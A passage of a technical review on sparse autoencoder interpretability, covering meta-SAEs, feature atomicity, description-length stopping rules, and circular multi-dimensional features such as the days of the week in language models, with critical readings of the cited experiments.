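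A commenter on the 2024 post similarly objected that a smaller, lossy meta-SAE might compress even an ideal dictionary by discarding rare properties. Another commenter replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but wasn't sure that such a dictionary was possible or desirable. The disagreement is about what "atomic" means. If atomic features must be geometrically unrelated, meta-SAEs are a reasonable test of atomicity and ordinary SAEs fail it, but if they can resemble each other, compressing a latent doesn't show that it has parts.

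Even an exact sum would not determine which feature is the compound. Bussmann and Leask found a latent for weekdays in the 768-latent SAE and separate latents for the individual days in the 49,152-latent SAE. The weekday direction was close to the average of the day directions. By the reasoning applied to Einstein, "weekday" is a compound of Monday, Tuesday and so on, because it is a sum of a few interpretable directions. But we could equally say that "Monday" consists of "weekday" plus whatever distinguishes Monday from the other days. Both readings are consistent with the algebra, so we need some other support for claiming that one of them gives the real parts.

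The 2024 post gives one reason to prefer general parts. Einstein is always a scientist, German-born and famous, so the sparsest code uses one latent that adds all of these properties at once. The same incentive produces absorption. It supports the conclusion that the *latent* is not atomic, but it doesn't establish whether the network has atomic *features*. "Scientist" might be one, and so might whatever is left of Einstein after the general properties are removed.

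### Editing Tokyo

A more direct way to test whether meta-latents are real parts is to change one and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask tried this with facts about cities. When they replaced the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, GPT-2 Small switched all four answers about Tokyo, preferring France, French, Europe and the euro. Editing meta-latents instead let them change the language to French and the currency to the euro while the country remained Japan and the continent Asia.

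We would expect this finer control if the meta-latents were parts, but the details are less convincing. The successful edit removed three of Tokyo's meta-latents, for city references, names starting with "T" and references to Japan, and added one from Paris for features of Romance languages. The model still placed Tokyo in Japan, even though the edit had removed the meta-latent for Japan. When the researchers made the same removals but added a meta-latent for the letters "-us", the model placed Tokyo in France. They found these edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and call the experiment an informal case study. With that much searching and so few cities, some edits could have worked by luck.

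### The stopping question, one level down

Researchers choose a meta-SAE's dictionary size and sparsity level. The average of about four parts per latent is a training setting, so it can't be evidence that latents typically have four parts. Dictionary size matters as much. With 49,152 meta-latents, the meta-SAE could copy every decoder direction and use one meta-latent for each, and every latent would then appear indivisible. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask expect this outcome, and they don't claim that a series of meta-SAEs, each trained on the previous one, would produce increasingly atomic units.

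The meta-latents also closely resemble the latents of an ordinary small SAE, and many have a close match in the SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in larger SAEs are compositions of latents in smaller ones. The results could equally mean that decomposing a large SAE's latents into a small set of meta-latents roughly reproduces the small SAE we could have trained directly.

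This also conflicts with stitching. The closest match to the Einstein latent in the 3,072-latent SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.39, below the threshold of 0.7. Stitching would therefore class Einstein as novel relative to that dictionary, while the meta-SAE decomposes it into concepts that the dictionary mostly has. Both descriptions can be partly right, since a latent can combine familiar components with something new, but sorting latents into two classes hides this.

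How easily latents can be decomposed depends on how the original SAE was trained. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on dictionaries of 36,864 latents, with one meta-latent for every four latents. The meta-SAEs explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions of a BatchTopK SAE and 42 per cent for a Matryoshka SAE. Both SAEs were trained on activations from the same language model, so at least some of the structure that latents share comes from the SAE's training objective and not from the model's own features.

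Leask and colleagues studied two language models, did not include SAEs as large as those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and say that their methods identify neither the canonical units nor the right dictionary size for a task. They conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set of units, and are unsure whether one exists. The evidence supports a conclusion of about that strength. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues instead that atomic features exist and that even undersized SAEs can recover some of them, which then persist in larger SAEs.

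### Training latents that resist decomposition

If meta-SAEs can detect compound latents, researchers can also use them to discourage such latents during training. OrtSAE, one of the designs compared with C²R, only pushes apart pairs of similar decoder directions. This makes neighbouring directions much less similar, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found in *OrtSAE* (2025) that it lowers a composition score based on meta-SAEs by only 15 per cent on Gemma-2-2B. A latent can be a sum of several others without being very similar to any one of them, so separating pairs removes only some of the structure that a meta-SAE can use.

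Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalises that structure directly by training an SAE and a meta-SAE together. For each decoder direction dᵢ, the meta-SAE produces an approximation d̂ᵢ, and the main SAE pays a penalty of

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

The penalty is 1 if the meta-SAE rebuilds the direction perfectly. With σ² = 1 and directions of length one, it falls to 0.61 if the meta-SAE fails to capture half the squared length, and to 0.37 if it captures nothing. The loss includes the average penalty multiplied by a weight. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the meta-SAE fixed, and five steps for the meta-SAE, which learns to compress the new directions. The main SAE therefore has to keep moving its directions away from whatever the meta-SAE has learned.

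Levinson trained an SAE with 20,480 latents alongside a meta-SAE with 1,800 on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large. The main measure was co-occurrence, the average absolute correlation between the on-off firing patterns of each pair of latents. In the best of nine settings, co-occurrence was 7.5 per cent lower than in an SAE trained alone, and reconstruction error was 9.3 per cent higher. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the language model's prediction loss by 3.1 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the SAE trained alone.

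The reduction may be smaller than it looks. Levinson reports an average co-occurrence of 0.00227 for the comparison SAE, which implies about 0.00210 for the jointly trained one. But four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged about 0.00215, with very little variation between runs, and the jointly trained SAE is only about 2 per cent below that. Levinson doesn't explain why the comparison SAE scored so much higher than the other four.

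The reported results don't fit Levinson's further claim that the effect grows steadily with the weight of the penalty. With σ² = 1, co-occurrence fell by 3.8 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and by 7.5 per cent at 0.3, but rose by 2.8 per cent at 1. Levinson attributes the failure at high weights to the penalty starting to force apart directions that share structure for good reason. If this is right, researchers have to decide how much shared structure is legitimate before they can set the weight.

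In an independent check, a language model used a description of each latent to try to tell a real example of the latent firing from one with the most important words replaced. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Joint training raised the average score from 0.230 to 0.248, a gain of 7.6 per cent that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But when Levinson matched each latent with its closest counterpart in the other SAE, the jointly trained latent scored higher in only 51.6 per cent of pairs, so the typical latent hardly changed.

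Levinson's examples are easier to assess. The SAE trained alone had one latent for the word "too", while the jointly trained SAE had one for "too" meaning "excessively" and another for "too" meaning "also". Separating the two meanings seems like an improvement, but the judge scored the original latent 0.73 and the two new ones 0.68 and 0.17. Levinson argues that true splitting, unlike narrowing, should produce several new latents that each fire along with the old one, and finds this pattern. Ordinary feature splitting in a larger dictionary also produces it, so the pattern can't show that the new latents are closer to being indivisible.

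The results for Gemma 2 9B, a larger Google model, are more tentative. The same setting raised the judge's scores by 8.6 per cent and separated the food and browser senses of "cookie". But the SAEs had not finished training, and the changes in co-occurrence were small and inconsistent. Levinson tested one layer in each model and did not vary the size of the meta-SAE relative to the main one. On GPT-2 Large, a latent therefore counts as more atomic if it is hard to rebuild from about eight of 1,800 directions, and a meta-SAE with more directions to choose from might still decompose it.

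## Can description length tell us when to stop splitting?

None of the training objectives so far penalizes the size of the dictionary, so researchers have to choose it themselves. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest treating an SAE as a code for sending activation vectors, and choosing the dictionary that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. Widening the dictionary reduces the number of latents active per input, so there are fewer values to send, but it takes more bits to specify which latents are active. The total should be lowest at some intermediate size, and splitting would stop there.

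### An SAE as a code

The sender transmits the decoder once, then transmits which latents are active and how strongly for each activation vector. The receiver runs the decoder on these values to approximate each vector. The description length is the total number of bits sent. Researchers compare description lengths only among SAEs whose error is below a fixed tolerance. They can set the tolerance on the squared error, or on the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. The decoder's share of the description length shrinks as the number of vectors grows, so Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of the count.

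A short code isn't necessarily interpretable. In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) compressed the activations after the third block of a network with GPT-2 Small's architecture from 12,288 bits per token to 150, without making its predictions worse. But decoding each token's bits requires a transformer that also uses earlier tokens, so the bits don't divide into separate features.

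Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity, which says that the explanation of a set of active latents must be the sum of the explanations of each latent. Without it, a person studying 25,000 latents would have to consider more than 300 million pairs, and far more triples. An ordinary SAE decoder meets the requirement because each latent adds its own direction whatever else is active. Because of this requirement, they also count the bits for each latent separately and add them up, even when a different code could save bits by using the tendency of certain latents to fire together.

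### The count for GPT-2

If B is the number of bits for each active value and D is the dictionary size, the description length per input is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where log₂ D is the number of bits needed to pick one latent out of D. A public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small has an L0 of 65 and about 25,000 latents. With 7 bits per value, each active latent costs 7 + 14.6 = 21.6 bits, and the total is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and give its cost as 13,993 bits.

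The last figure, 13,993 bits, seems to be a mistake. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, log₂ D is 1,999. The formula adds 7 to this number, but 13,993 is 7 times it. The corrected cost is 2,006 bits, so one latent per input has a shorter code than the raw activations, though the usual SAE still has the shortest. The comparison also favours the usual SAE, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because that SAE explains only 93 per cent of the variance and they treat the other two codes as lossless.

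A bigger problem with the lookup table is that no dataset contains every possible text. For a dataset of 500 million activation vectors, a table with one latent per vector needs only 29 bits to identify the right latent and at most 36 bits in total, far below 1,405. The table does worse only if we count the decoder or measure the error on new text, which the table would reconstruct badly. At 7 bits per number, the table's 500 million decoder directions add 5,376 bits per token, while the decoder of the 25,000-latent SAE adds about 0.3 bits. Leaving out the decoder is therefore safe only if the dictionary doesn't grow along with the data.

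The formula also only weakly penalizes larger dictionaries at ordinary sizes. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so going from 25,000 latents to 50,000 shortens the description if it lowers L0 from 65 to 62 at the same error.

### When splitting saves bits

Some splitting is desirable because it adds a distinction the smaller dictionary lacked. Ayonrinde and colleagues want to prevent splitting that only recombines directions the SAE already has in a sparser way. In their example, two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. The split dictionary has three latents, for "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B together". Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly.

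A latent that is active with probability p costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input on average. This is its entropy, which is low for a latent that is nearly always off because the receiver can usually guess its state. Suppose A and B each occur on 10 per cent of inputs. The two separate latents then cost 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits. If the features are independent, they occur together on 1 per cent of inputs, and the split dictionary costs 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. If they occur together on 8 per cent, it costs 2 × H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685 bits.

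| A and B together | L0, separate | L0, split | Bits, separate | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of inputs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8 per cent of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, so a sparsity penalty always favours it. It shortens the description only if the features occur together on more than about 2.5 per cent of inputs, which is two and a half times as often as chance would predict. In a dictionary of fixed size, the threshold is higher because the third latent could instead represent a new feature and reduce the error, as Ayonrinde and colleagues explain in the forum version of their paper.

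This improves on sparsity, but the result depends on coding each latent separately. A code that exploited the relations between latents would need 0.938 bits in the first case and 0.680 in the second for either dictionary, because the active latents in one determine the active latents in the other. The two dictionaries carry the same information, and their description lengths differ because independent additivity requires each latent to be coded separately.

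The same calculation favours the wrong dictionary for the coloured shapes that Leask and colleagues used to explain atomicity. Suppose every input contains one object, and the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes are equally common. The six latents for single colours and shapes are each active a third of the time, and take 6 × H(1/3) = 5.51 bits to encode. The nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" take only 9 × H(1/9) = 4.53 bits, even though colour and shape are independent. Coding latents one at a time uses more bits than necessary when exactly one of a group can be active, because the code ignores the fact that one latent firing rules out the rest. The six-latent dictionary has two such groups, colours and shapes, while the nine-latent dictionary has one.

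Absorption also shortens the description. In the earlier example, where the parent feature is active on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent, a clean pair of latents takes H(0.25) + H(0.05) = 1.10 bits, and an absorbing pair takes H(0.20) + H(0.05) = 1.01 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues handle hierarchies like this by changing the code. In their example of animals and birds, the sender transmits the state of "bird" only when "animal" is active. With the numbers above, this takes H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.20) = 0.99 bits, slightly less than the absorbing pair, and they point out that the hierarchical code is always the shorter of the two. They argue that it keeps independent additivity, because a person can understand each tree of latents on its own. Tree SAEs have this structure, as do the hierarchical SAEs in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*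 (2025). The latter showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs and fewer redundant latents across languages. These results are encouraging for the design, but they don't measure description length.

### Handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues ran the whole procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs of different widths and sparsity levels, usually for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and kept those with a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on test images. They then rounded the activations as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, which left about 5 bits per active value, and added up the entropies of the latents.

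- **Narrow dictionaries with a high L0** learned small fragments of digits, or dense patterns spread over the whole image. Description length rose in proportion to L0, since most of the bits went on the values.
- **Wide dictionaries with a low L0** learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. Few were active at once, but specifying which ones took many bits.
- **The dictionary with the shortest code** was in between. Its latents looked like pen strokes, most of which could be part of several different digits.

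A person might choose strokes as the parts of a digit, but the SAEs were given no information about them. Ayonrinde and colleagues also cite some earlier support for a minimum of this kind. In a 2023 experiment by Bricken and colleagues on synthetic data, a measure of entropy dipped at the dictionary size that matched the true number of features.

The MNIST result is weaker evidence about neural networks. The SAEs decomposed images rather than a network's activations, so there were no internal features to compare the strokes with. The judgement that strokes are the best parts was also made by eye. The widest SAEs were at a disadvantage too, because the researchers had to stop training them early to prevent overfitting, which made their latents noisy.

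### What moves the minimum

The tolerance has a large effect. Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that, depending on the tolerance and the dataset, they can't always rule out extremely sparse solutions. A loose tolerance can also remove rare features. If leaving out a feature adds 1 to the squared error whenever it occurs, and it occurs on one input in 10,000, leaving it out adds only 0.0001 to the average. The shortest code may then have no latent for that feature, even if it is a dangerous one that researchers want to find.

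It also matters which error the tolerance applies to. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstructions but weren't at the same disadvantage on the language model's prediction loss. A strict limit on squared error could therefore exclude a dictionary that a limit on prediction loss would allow.

Numerical precision is harder to set freely than the formula suggests. Restricting latents to 0 or 1 would remove the B bits. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried this on SmolLM2, a family of small language models, mainly with transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict a layer component's output from its input. The error rose, and the binary transcoders developed latents that fired extremely often and that the judge could not interpret. The most frequent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no latent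 in the ordinary version fired on more than 10 per cent. The average binary latent was easier to interpret, but the ordinary latents did slightly better when latents were weighted by how often they fired. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information usually carried by weak activations had moved into the frequent latents. If so, using fewer bits for the values means using more bits elsewhere in the description.

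The dependence on data is the most awkward for anyone who wants the features of a *model*. In the two-feature example, moving from text where A and B are independent to text where they usually occur together changes which dictionary gives the shortest description, even if the language model stays the same. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove something similar for a toy SAE with two latents and three perpendicular concepts. Replacing a latent for one concept with a latent for that concept plus another lowers the error exactly when the first concept occurs with the second more often than without it. They count active latents instead of bits, so the proof doesn't apply directly to description length, but they also conclude that the text used for training determines which concepts an efficient SAE merges.

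### Evidence from language models

A direct test would train SAEs of many widths on a language model, hold the prediction loss fixed, count the bits, and check whether the dictionary with the fewest bits was better by some independent standard. No published experiment seems to have done this. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) also minimises a description length, but it decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations.

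*Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* proposes a narrower use for description length, choosing between different explanations of the same activations. It gives an example from Gemma Scope in which one dictionary allows such explanations with equal L0 and equal error. The same thing can happen in two dimensions. If a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the vector (2, 1) is twice the first plus the second, or the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both combinations are exact and use two latents. The formula with log₂ D can't separate them either, but the entropy count can, because naming a common latent takes fewer bits than naming a rare one. A shorter description doesn't show that the model uses the more common direction.

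An experiment in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) shows that the formula can give almost the same description length to two SAEs that preserve different information, even when their reconstruction errors are also close. Deshpande trained pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 Small. One SAE in each pair had the usual loss, and the other had an extra term that penalised changes in what linear probes could predict from the activations. The two had nearly the same reconstruction error and an L0 of about 31, so at 7 bits per value the formula gives roughly 650 bits per token for both. Deshpande then fitted new probes to the reconstructions and compared their predictions with those of probes on the original activations. The difference was 10.6 to 11.4 per cent smaller for the SAE trained with the extra term.

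This doesn't make the second SAE a better account of the model. Its reconstructions did worse on IOI, a standard test of GPT-2's behaviour, and a similar pair of SAEs for a Pythia model showed no gain when probes could use only a few latents. A new probe can pick up information that the model's later layers ignore, so an SAE can preserve more of what probes detect without preserving what the model uses.

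Mencattini and colleagues found some evidence that compression and interpretability go together, although they interpret it differently. They compared pairs of TopK SAEs for a Gemma model in which one SAE had both lower L0 and lower error than the other, or was lower on one measure and equal on the other. In 89 per cent of these pairs, the more efficient SAE also got the better interpretability score from a language-model judge. They conclude that the judge is unreliable, because their theory predicts that a tighter budget should force an SAE to mix more concepts. But the theory concerns the best possible SAE at each budget, and an SAE that is worse on both measures may be badly trained. The result is at least as consistent with Ayonrinde and colleagues' view that better codes make better explanations. It is only suggestive, because the comparison leaves out dictionary size, which a stopping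 rule has to determine.

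## Can an indivisible feature have more than one dimension?

Every stopping rule so far concerns how many directions a dictionary should have, on the assumption that each feature is a single direction. But several language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which lies in a plane. If that plane is a single feature, an SAE that covers it with seven latents has split an indivisible feature, and changing the size of the dictionary won't undo the split.

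### What makes a feature irreducible

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a way to tell whether a plane, or a larger space, holds one feature or several. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point in a space of d dimensions to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift this space so that its coordinates divide into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

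- The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), and knowing a gives no information about b.
- The inputs are a mixture of two groups that don't overlap, and b is always zero in one of the groups.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

A dog-breed feature is easy to divide if the network gives each of ten breeds its own axis. A text about poodles then has the value 1 on the poodle axis and 0 on the other nine. This ten-dimensional feature is a mixture because each breed has a nonzero value only on its own axis, so it divides into ten one-dimensional features that never occur together.

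Latitude and longitude always occur together, but Engels and colleagues count them as two features because they are independent. In real text they are only roughly independent. A place at 35 degrees south is probably in Australia, southern Africa or the south of South America, so its latitude narrows down its longitude. Whether location is one feature or two therefore depends partly on which places appear in the text.

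The days of the week are harder to divide. On a circle, a day's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates are far from independent, however the circle is rotated. But under a literal reading of the mixture condition, seven exact points would still count as divisible, because a line through Monday and Thursday contains two sevenths of the inputs.

Real activations are noisy and don't meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. Despite its name, the index is zero for a perfectly separable feature and higher for an irreducible one. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fit in a narrow band around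 some line or, in higher dimensions, some flat surface. The band extends on each side by a tenth of the inputs' root-mean-square distance from the line.

Ten equally common breeds have a mixture index of 0.9. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle have 0.29, and an evenly filled circle has 0.22. The index clearly separates breeds from days, but it has no natural threshold, and Engels and colleagues concede that its scores give a degree of reducibility that may be subjective.

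They used this definition to revise the idea of superposition. In their version, an activation vector is a sum of a few irreducible features, each in its own low-dimensional space, and these spaces are nearly perpendicular. They prove that the number of these spaces can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the layer. But the guaranteed number falls quickly as the spaces have more dimensions, which would favor using as few dimensions per feature as possible.

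### Searching for circles

An SAE returns individual directions, but a plane should still be detectable from groups of them. Two latents could in principle span a plane, but both would have to fire on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues expected the SAE to instead learn many latents pointing in different directions within the plane, with neighbouring latents highly similar. They grouped latents by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes the reconstructions formed.

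The method worked on synthetic data. When an SAE with 64 latents was trained on activations from two circles in perpendicular planes, its latent clusters matched the two planes exactly. Although each plane was unique, it had no canonical set of directions for the SAE to find, and the latents within one circle spread out around the edge.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. Three formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they sorted 65,536 latents into about 2,700 clusters, inspected about 2,000, and again found circles for the days and months. Mistral's circles had extra points in sensible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

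Ranking GPT-2's 1,000 clusters by the two indices combined placed the same features near the top without anyone looking at plots. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. But months fell to 105th with a different way of combining the indices, and several clusters with better scores had no obvious interpretation.

This is good evidence that circular features exist but gives little reason to think they are common. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few. Most multi-dimensional features might have more than two dimensions, the clustering might be too weak to find them, or there might not be many.

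### Changing the day

A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model of similar size, answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can represent days in a circle without being able to calculate with it.

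They then moved the model's representation of the day and checked whether the answer changed to match. The intervention had four steps:

1. Reduce the activations at the day's token to the five directions in which they vary most.
2. Fit a linear map from these five numbers to the day's position on a circle.
3. Replace that position with the position of a different day.
4. Replace everything else in the activation vector with its average over all the prompts.

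The last step removes any other information about the original day. The researchers made 294 of these replacements for weekdays and 1,584 for months at each layer. In the early layers of both models, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day.

Intervening in the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents also changed the model's answer. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means the intervention succeeded. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the task and −2.01 for a circle fitted inside the SAE's plane. When they applied the same two circles at layer 6, the directly fitted one had no effect (0.03), while the one from the SAE averaged −2.32. This suggests that the SAE's plane was not just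 an accident of the prompts.

They also moved the representation to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle, which neither coordinate determines on its own. In a separate test, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, so the positions between days are meaningful too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, whose predictions changed smoothly as an activation was moved gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday". The same happened with colours and temperatures.

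The circle doesn't fully explain how Mistral does the arithmetic. Mistral failed all seven prompts that asked it to add seven days, which should be the easiest case because it is a full turn of the circle. The interventions show that the plane is enough to control the answer, but they don't show that it is irreducible, which is a statistical claim. Engels and colleagues also considered a functional definition, under which a space is reducible if we can run two perpendicular parts of it through the rest of the model separately, add the outputs and get the same answer as running them together. They set this definition aside because it requires a chosen set of prompts and so can't guide an open-ended search.

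### Why a circle never runs out of latents

Suppose activations fill a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may be active at a time. With n evenly spaced decoder directions, the worst-placed point lies halfway between two of them, at an angle of π/n from each. The closest the SAE can get is the point's projection onto one of those directions, which leaves an error of

sin(π/n)

The SAE needs 32 latents to bring the worst error down to 0.1, 63 for 0.05, and 315 for 0.01. Halving the error takes about twice as many latents, and no finite number makes it zero. Each latent could look interpretable, perhaps firing only on Monday evenings, so a researcher who saw them would have no sign that the splitting had gone too far.

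If two latents can be active at once, three directions are enough to represent every point on the circle. The three directions from the first worked example, 120 degrees apart, divide the plane into three wedges, and any point is a sum of non-negative multiples of the two directions that border its wedge. For example, (0.5, 0.87) is d₁ + d₂. The endless splitting therefore comes from the limit on active latents rather than from the circle itself.

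As in that example, an L1 penalty still rewards extra directions, but by less and less. With n evenly spaced directions, the largest sum of activations that any point needs is 1/cos(π/n), which is 2 for three directions, 1.15 for six, 1.04 for twelve and 1.01 for 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds*, saw this when they trained ReLU SAEs on a circle. The SAEs slightly reduced their loss by covering it with more latents that each fired less often. (A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a feature's values vary continuously.)

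In a small dictionary, competition for latents would probably prevent this, because dividing a circle again gains little. But a very wide dictionary could keep growing while the number of distinct features in it barely changes.

This assumes that the activations fill the circle. If a model represented the days with only seven exact points, seven latents would reconstruct them perfectly and the splitting would stop. The intermediate points in Mistral suggest that it doesn't represent the days this way.

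### The general covering rule

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the circle argument to features of any dimension. They ask how many directions a dictionary needs so that, for every value of the feature, some combination of at most k directions comes within a distance ε of it. If the answer is more than k, different values have to use different sets of latents, and they say that the feature splits. For a feature with d dimensions and size t, they prove that the number of directions is at least

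C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

whenever k is less than d, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions reconstructs the feature exactly. They allow negative activations, so for a circle even two directions are enough when k is 2. The proof also requires the feature to fill at least a small patch of its space, which rules out a handful of isolated points.

With one active latent, halving the error doubles this bound for a circle, quadruples it for a three-dimensional feature, and multiplies it by 32,768 for a 16-dimensional feature. With four active latents, the factor for 16 dimensions falls to 8, so the bound's growth depends strongly on how many latents can be active.

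Dalili and Mahdavi checked this on synthetic activations, each a sum of four features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. A TopK SAE limited to 64 latents per input, or 16 per feature on average, spread each 16-dimensional feature over about 32 latents and explained 93 per cent of the variance within those features. When the limit was 32 latents per input, it spread each one over 647 latents and explained only 47 per cent. It used about eight latents for each four-dimensional feature under either limit.

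They also prove that an L1 penalty rewards extra directions for features of any dimension, even when the dictionary already contains a basis. The result assumes the best possible activations for each dictionary and doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

### What SAEs do with curved features

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can represent a feature manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which together reconstruct every point. It can shatter the manifold, so that each latent covers one patch and distant patches share no latents. Or it can dilute the manifold across many overlapping latents, so that no small group can reconstruct it alone.

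One experiment mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space to test when SAEs capture features whole. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four latents active per input. They split the shapes into fragments when fewer latents were active and diluted them when more were. So whether an SAE returns whole features or fragments depends on a sparsity level that researchers choose before they know the features' dimensions.

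Bhalla and colleagues then trained five common SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents. None captured the manifolds compactly. For each manifold, they picked the most useful latents one at a time, and the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions, which is what dilution would produce.

The latents for years fit this picture less well. Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the final digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. These look more like two ordinary properties that together specify a year than like patches of a curve. Decade and final digit should be roughly independent in most text, so the years might be reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition.

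The Llama experiments also cast doubt on clustering by cosine similarity. Two latents for the same manifold can be perpendicular if they span a plane, or point in opposite directions if they cover distant parts of a circle. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and tried five measures for grouping them correctly. Cosine similarity and activation correlation failed. The clearest results came from how often one latent fires when another does, and from an Ising model, a model from physics that estimates how strongly two latents promote or suppress each other's firing after accounting for the other latents. The test used only nine latents, but a poor similarity measure would help explain why the search in GPT-2 and Mistral found so few circles. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered known manifolds for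 temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific writing.

### Making the unit a group of directions

If features can have several dimensions, an SAE could penalise the number of active features without penalising the number of directions within each one. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE, or SASA, does this by dividing its latents into groups of equal size. On each input, the groups with the largest total activation stay on and the rest switch off. Every latent in an active group can take any value, positive or negative, without adding to the number of active groups, so one group of two latents can represent every point on a circle. A further penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions within a group.

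For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that the best SASA always puts the whole feature in one group. The proof does not cover activations that contain several features.

On GPT-2 Small, they compared SASA with other designs, each with 24,576 decoder directions and 120 active latents. For SASA, this meant 20 active groups of six. They measured absorption for first letters and for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours.

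| Design | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Prediction quality kept | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 55.2% | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 46.4% | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 11.3% | 23.9% | 98.7% | 83.2% |

SASA had much less absorption but worse prediction quality (how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations) and a worse description score (how accurately a language model can predict a unit's firing from a written description). The Matryoshka SAE had the most first-letter absorption, the opposite of Bussmann and colleagues' result on Gemma-2-2B, so these rankings may not transfer between models and measures.

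SASA's advantage comes partly from its larger units. The family test scores a whole group of six directions for SASA but single latents for the other designs. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two directions, family absorption rose to 43.4 per cent, close to the Matryoshka SAE's rate. For a fairer comparison, they let a classifier use up to six directions from any design to predict which member of a family the text mentioned. The classifier was right 86.2 per cent of the time with SASA and 68.9 per cent with BatchTopK, the best of the others. With 24 directions, the scores were closer, at 94.8 and 86.7 per cent.

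In Mistral 7B, one SASA group contained the whole circle of months. Removing the group's component from an activation lowered the model's probability of repeating a month's name from 86 to 41 per cent. Adding a vector from the group to activations on other prompts raised the probability of a month from 6 to 79 per cent, while vectors from other groups and random vectors had little effect.

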